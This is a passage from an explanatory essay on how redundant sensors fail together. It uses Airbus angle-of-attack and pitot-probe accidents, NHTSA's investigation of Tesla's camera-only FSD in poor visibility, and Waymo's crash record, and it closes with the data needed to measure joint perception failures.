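The pilots then deliberately slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate the stall protection, a check that Airbus's programme places at about 14,000 feet. The protection never activated. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA report, the third sensor set off the stall warning when the speed had fallen to 99 knots. The crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people on board. Besides the frozen sensors, the investigators blamed the improvised check and the crew's lack of training for such flights.

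The stall protection and the stall warning used the same three sensors but different voting rules. The stall protection relied on the two sensors that agreed, but both were frozen, so it failed. The stall warning needed only one sensor, so the two frozen ones could not stop it from sounding.

The fault also showed up in the aircraft's weight, which one computer estimated from the angle of attack and another calculated from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. The comparison exposed the fault because the second calculation didn't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

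A similar failure in 2014 had the opposite effect. BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's accident investigation agency, describes an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Eight minutes later, two of its three sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and once that angle reached 4.2 degrees, the computers treated the frozen readings as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the captain stopped it by pulling the stick all the way back. During the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that still worked.

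Technicians on the ground received the readings from all three sensors by data link. They first suggested switching off the computer connected to the third sensor, which made no difference. Later they realised that the two matching sensors might be frozen. Almost an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off the computer for one of these, which disabled the protection. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely. Examiners found no damage or contamination in the sensors that explained the blockage.

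A month after the incident, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mandated an emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three air data computers. A later EASA directive, *Navigation*, deals with replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe has its own heating control and supplies its own computer. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris passed through a cloud of ice crystals over the Atlantic. The crystals entered the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. Investigators found no fault in the heating controls. The conditions exceeded what the probes could handle, and all three probes had the same design.

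The airspeed on the captain's display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the reading on the standby instrument dropped a few moments later. The flight computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed values. They reject a value that differs too much from the other two, and if the remaining two then disagree, they reject those as well. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling.

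Unlike on the A320, the wrong readings disagreed with each other, so the computers detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, so the pilots needed to hold the aircraft steady only for a short time. The procedure for unreliable airspeed uses known combinations of pitch and engine power, so it does not depend on the probes. Neither pilot called for it. They raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

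According to Dawn, the BEA's final report put the blame on the probes, the cockpit ergonomics and the pilots' actions. Airbus aircraft no longer use that type of probe, made by the French company Thales. Detecting the disagreement was not enough, because the crew that had to take over had little preparation for this situation. A car has the same problem if it withholds its perception output and hands control to a surprised driver.

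Accident reports show ways in which redundancy can fail, but not how often it does, so they don't provide a probability to use in a calculation for cars. Investigators examine flights on which redundant units failed together, whereas there is usually no public report when two good sensors outvote a bad one.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, detects the road with cameras alone. Tesla's owner's manuals list cameras behind the windscreen, in the door pillars, on the front wings and above the rear number plate. Most point in different directions, so they extend the car's view more than they back each other up. The cameras behind the windscreen also look through the same glass.

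Tesla's cars used to have a forward radar as well as cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor. FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so the driver is the second channel, and the software's alert is supposed to tell the driver when to take over. Fog and low sun also impair human sight, so an early alert is more important.

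NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and was examining six more that might be related.

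The agency found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The cameras therefore did not show the obstacle clearly enough, and the software did not recognise that they were impaired.

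Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably best treated as a minimum.

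NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, one request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wants the related messages, test records and data. It is also asking about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla faces fines of up to $27,874 a day if it does not answer. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or be closed without one, and in July neither had happened.

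The findings are good evidence that a car that relies only on cameras needs to recognise when they are impaired, and that Tesla's software sometimes failed to do so. They are weaker evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar works in fog and dust and is good at detecting vehicles, so it might well have helped where FSD missed the vehicle ahead. It is less clear whether the type of radar Tesla removed would have detected a pedestrian in time. The internal document may contain test results on this question.

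### Waymo's sensors and crash record

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver. When Waymo presented its sixth-generation system in 2024, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars in the previous generation. In December 2025 the company described a network that fuses the camera, lidar and radar data and passes the result to the rest of the driving software. By that description, Waymo's cars use sensor fusion rather than separate channels.

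Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the analysis in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A difference of this size over so many miles is very unlikely to be chance, but the result depends on how well the human drivers match Waymo's cars in roads and driving conditions.

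There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers would have had fewer than two fatal accidents over Waymo's 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres), based on the estimate of Gottschalk and colleagues. One accident more or less would therefore greatly change the comparison.

The same Fortune article reported that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. That same month, the Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

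A recall is evidence of a perception failure only if the cars failed to detect or identify something. The number of recalls does not show whether they did, and neither does the freeway incident by itself. A car that enters a closure may have missed the barriers, or it may have detected them and chosen the wrong path.

Two earlier Waymo recalls followed errors that more sensors would probably not have prevented. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an unusual angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. In 2024 another Waymo car hit a telephone pole, and the company said the software had underestimated the damage a collision with the pole would cause. The pickup crashes also resemble the Ariane failure, because two vehicles with separate sensors but the same software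 made the same mistake in the same situation.

### Why fleet records don't isolate the sensors

Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's does not isolate the effect of lidar and radar, because the fleets differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars drive without supervision in a limited number of cities that the company has mapped in detail, while Tesla's system works on a far wider range of roads with a driver who can intervene. The companies also use different software and have different information about their crashes. Waymo operates its own fleet, whereas Tesla has said that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly.

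Driver supervision alone can give a system that makes more errors a lower crash rate. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver prevents 95 per cent of the crashes that would result. The fleet then has one crash every 200,000 miles. Another system, without a driver, makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles, and each error leads to a crash. The supervised fleet has half the crash rate, although its system errs ten times as often.

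The NHTSA investigation does not provide a crash rate either. It covers nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, but calculating a rate requires the miles driven with FSD on in glare, fog or dust. Drivers may also switch the system off when visibility is poor, which would reduce crashes without improving the cameras.

Tesla's removal of radar allows a fairer comparison, because the manufacturer and many of the vehicle models stayed the same. But Tesla introduced its software for detecting impaired cameras during the same transition, and it has changed the driving software many times since. A simple comparison of crashes before and after 2021 would mix the effects of all these changes.

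Crash records can show how safe a whole system is on the roads where it drives. They rarely show whether two models or sensor channels erred together, because a crash report describes what the car did, not what each network detected. A fused system may not even produce separate camera and lidar results to report. The A321 investigation could identify the two frozen sensors because the aircraft recorded each one separately.

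### What data would answer the question

A company with several models or channels would need to store each one's output before voting or fusion, along with the weather and the condition of the sensors. It would need these records from ordinary drives as well as crashes, because when a second channel works, it often prevents the crash. It would also need a reliable record of what was on the road, preferably from people labeling a random sample of recordings.

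This need not take an enormous amount of labelling. Suppose one channel misses 1 per cent of relevant objects and both channels miss the same 0.2 per cent. A sample of 50,000 objects from separate scenes would contain about 100 joint misses, enough to estimate the joint rate to within about 20 per cent. The company could then repeat the count for night, rain, fog and low sun.

The company could measure the effect of a shared input by running extra networks in the background, without letting them control the car. Two networks would process the same frame from the left camera. On the same drive, the second network would also process the frame from the right camera. The roads, the weather and the models would be identical, so any difference in how often both networks miss the same object would come from the images. A third network that uses only lidar and radar would show how much a different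 kind of sensor adds.

Measuring the rate of rare, serious failures takes much more driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. If a fleet with two separate channels drove that far and recorded no joint failure, the company could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that joint failures occur less than once in 4.5 million hours. That limit is roughly twice the target rate of one in 10 million hours that Weast set for Mobileye's design. A large robotaxi fleet therefore drives enough to test such claims, if it carries separate channels and records what each one detects.

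During the A321 investigation, airlines sent the BFU analyses of how often single angle-of-attack sensors had wrongly reported a constant value in flight. The BFU planned to use these analyses to estimate the probability of a similar incident. But the airlines had used different methods, and counts for single sensors do not measure how often two freeze on the same flight.
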